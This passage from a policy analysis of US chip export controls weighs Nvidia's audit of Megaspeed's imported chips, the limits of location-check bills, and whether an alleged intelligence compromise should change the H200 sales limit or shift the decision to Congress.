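The Chip Security Act fits the allegations best, though Nvidia's audit shows the limits of location checks. In late 2025 Nvidia looked for the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had imported, and found about 86,000. Grunewald writes that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses. A location check would have flagged about 50,000 chips for not reporting their location, but it could not have shown whether they were in a warehouse or had been smuggled.

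The checks could also have started too late. Even if the Senate bill had become law the day Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, its 180-day deadline would have let them start as late as November 4, after Megaspeed had imported nearly all its chips.

The November rule is the only measure in the table that would have let officials stop the sales beforehand, and the administration issued it without Congress. This supports the view that enforcement and executive action matter more than new laws in this case. The bills may still be needed, because BIS can repeal its rule and the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts address problems unrelated to Megaspeed.

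### What a compromised executive would show

Even if the most serious allegation is true, and Chinese intelligence used the Megaspeed executive to influence what Huang told Trump, that would not show whether BIS should set its limit for sales to China at a TPP of 4,800 or 21,000. An H200 has the same effect in a Chinese data center whoever recommended selling it. The right limit depends on how much computing power the permitted chips would add, what China would do with it, and how many Chinese chips they would replace.

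The scandal would be a reason to trust Huang's word less. He was well placed to know where Nvidia's chips went, and he said there was no evidence of diversion, a claim he has since withdrawn. Officials who relied on such statements should check them against other evidence. But the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology does not rest on his word. Thompson and Mueller, who have no known connection to the affair, also oppose a strict ban, and anyone who rejects their view has to answer it on its merits.

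If Beijing went to such lengths to influence chip exports, that is some evidence that the chips are very valuable to it. But an intelligence service would want a source close to Huang, given his access to Trump, under almost any export policy. An operation against him would be strong evidence for a lower limit only if it were much more likely if H200 sales harm the United States than if they don't.

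The type of chip involved is another reason to separate the scandal from the question of the limit. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s, part of the Blackwell generation. The administration approved H200 sales to China but forbids Blackwell sales there, so a dispute over older chips like the H200 has little to do with most of what Megaspeed allegedly diverted.

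The scandal is more relevant to who should decide on chip exports. Trump could allow H200 sales on his own after months of lobbying by one man. If Congress had to agree, a foreign government or a company would need to persuade many more people. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* adds that a law would strengthen the president's negotiating position with Beijing, because he could tell Xi he had no power to make concessions.

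That is an argument for a statute, but it doesn't settle what the statute should permit. Congress could write either the H200 policy or a ban into law. Anger at Nvidia could also lead it to choose badly, and a mistake in a law is harder to correct than one in a BIS rule.
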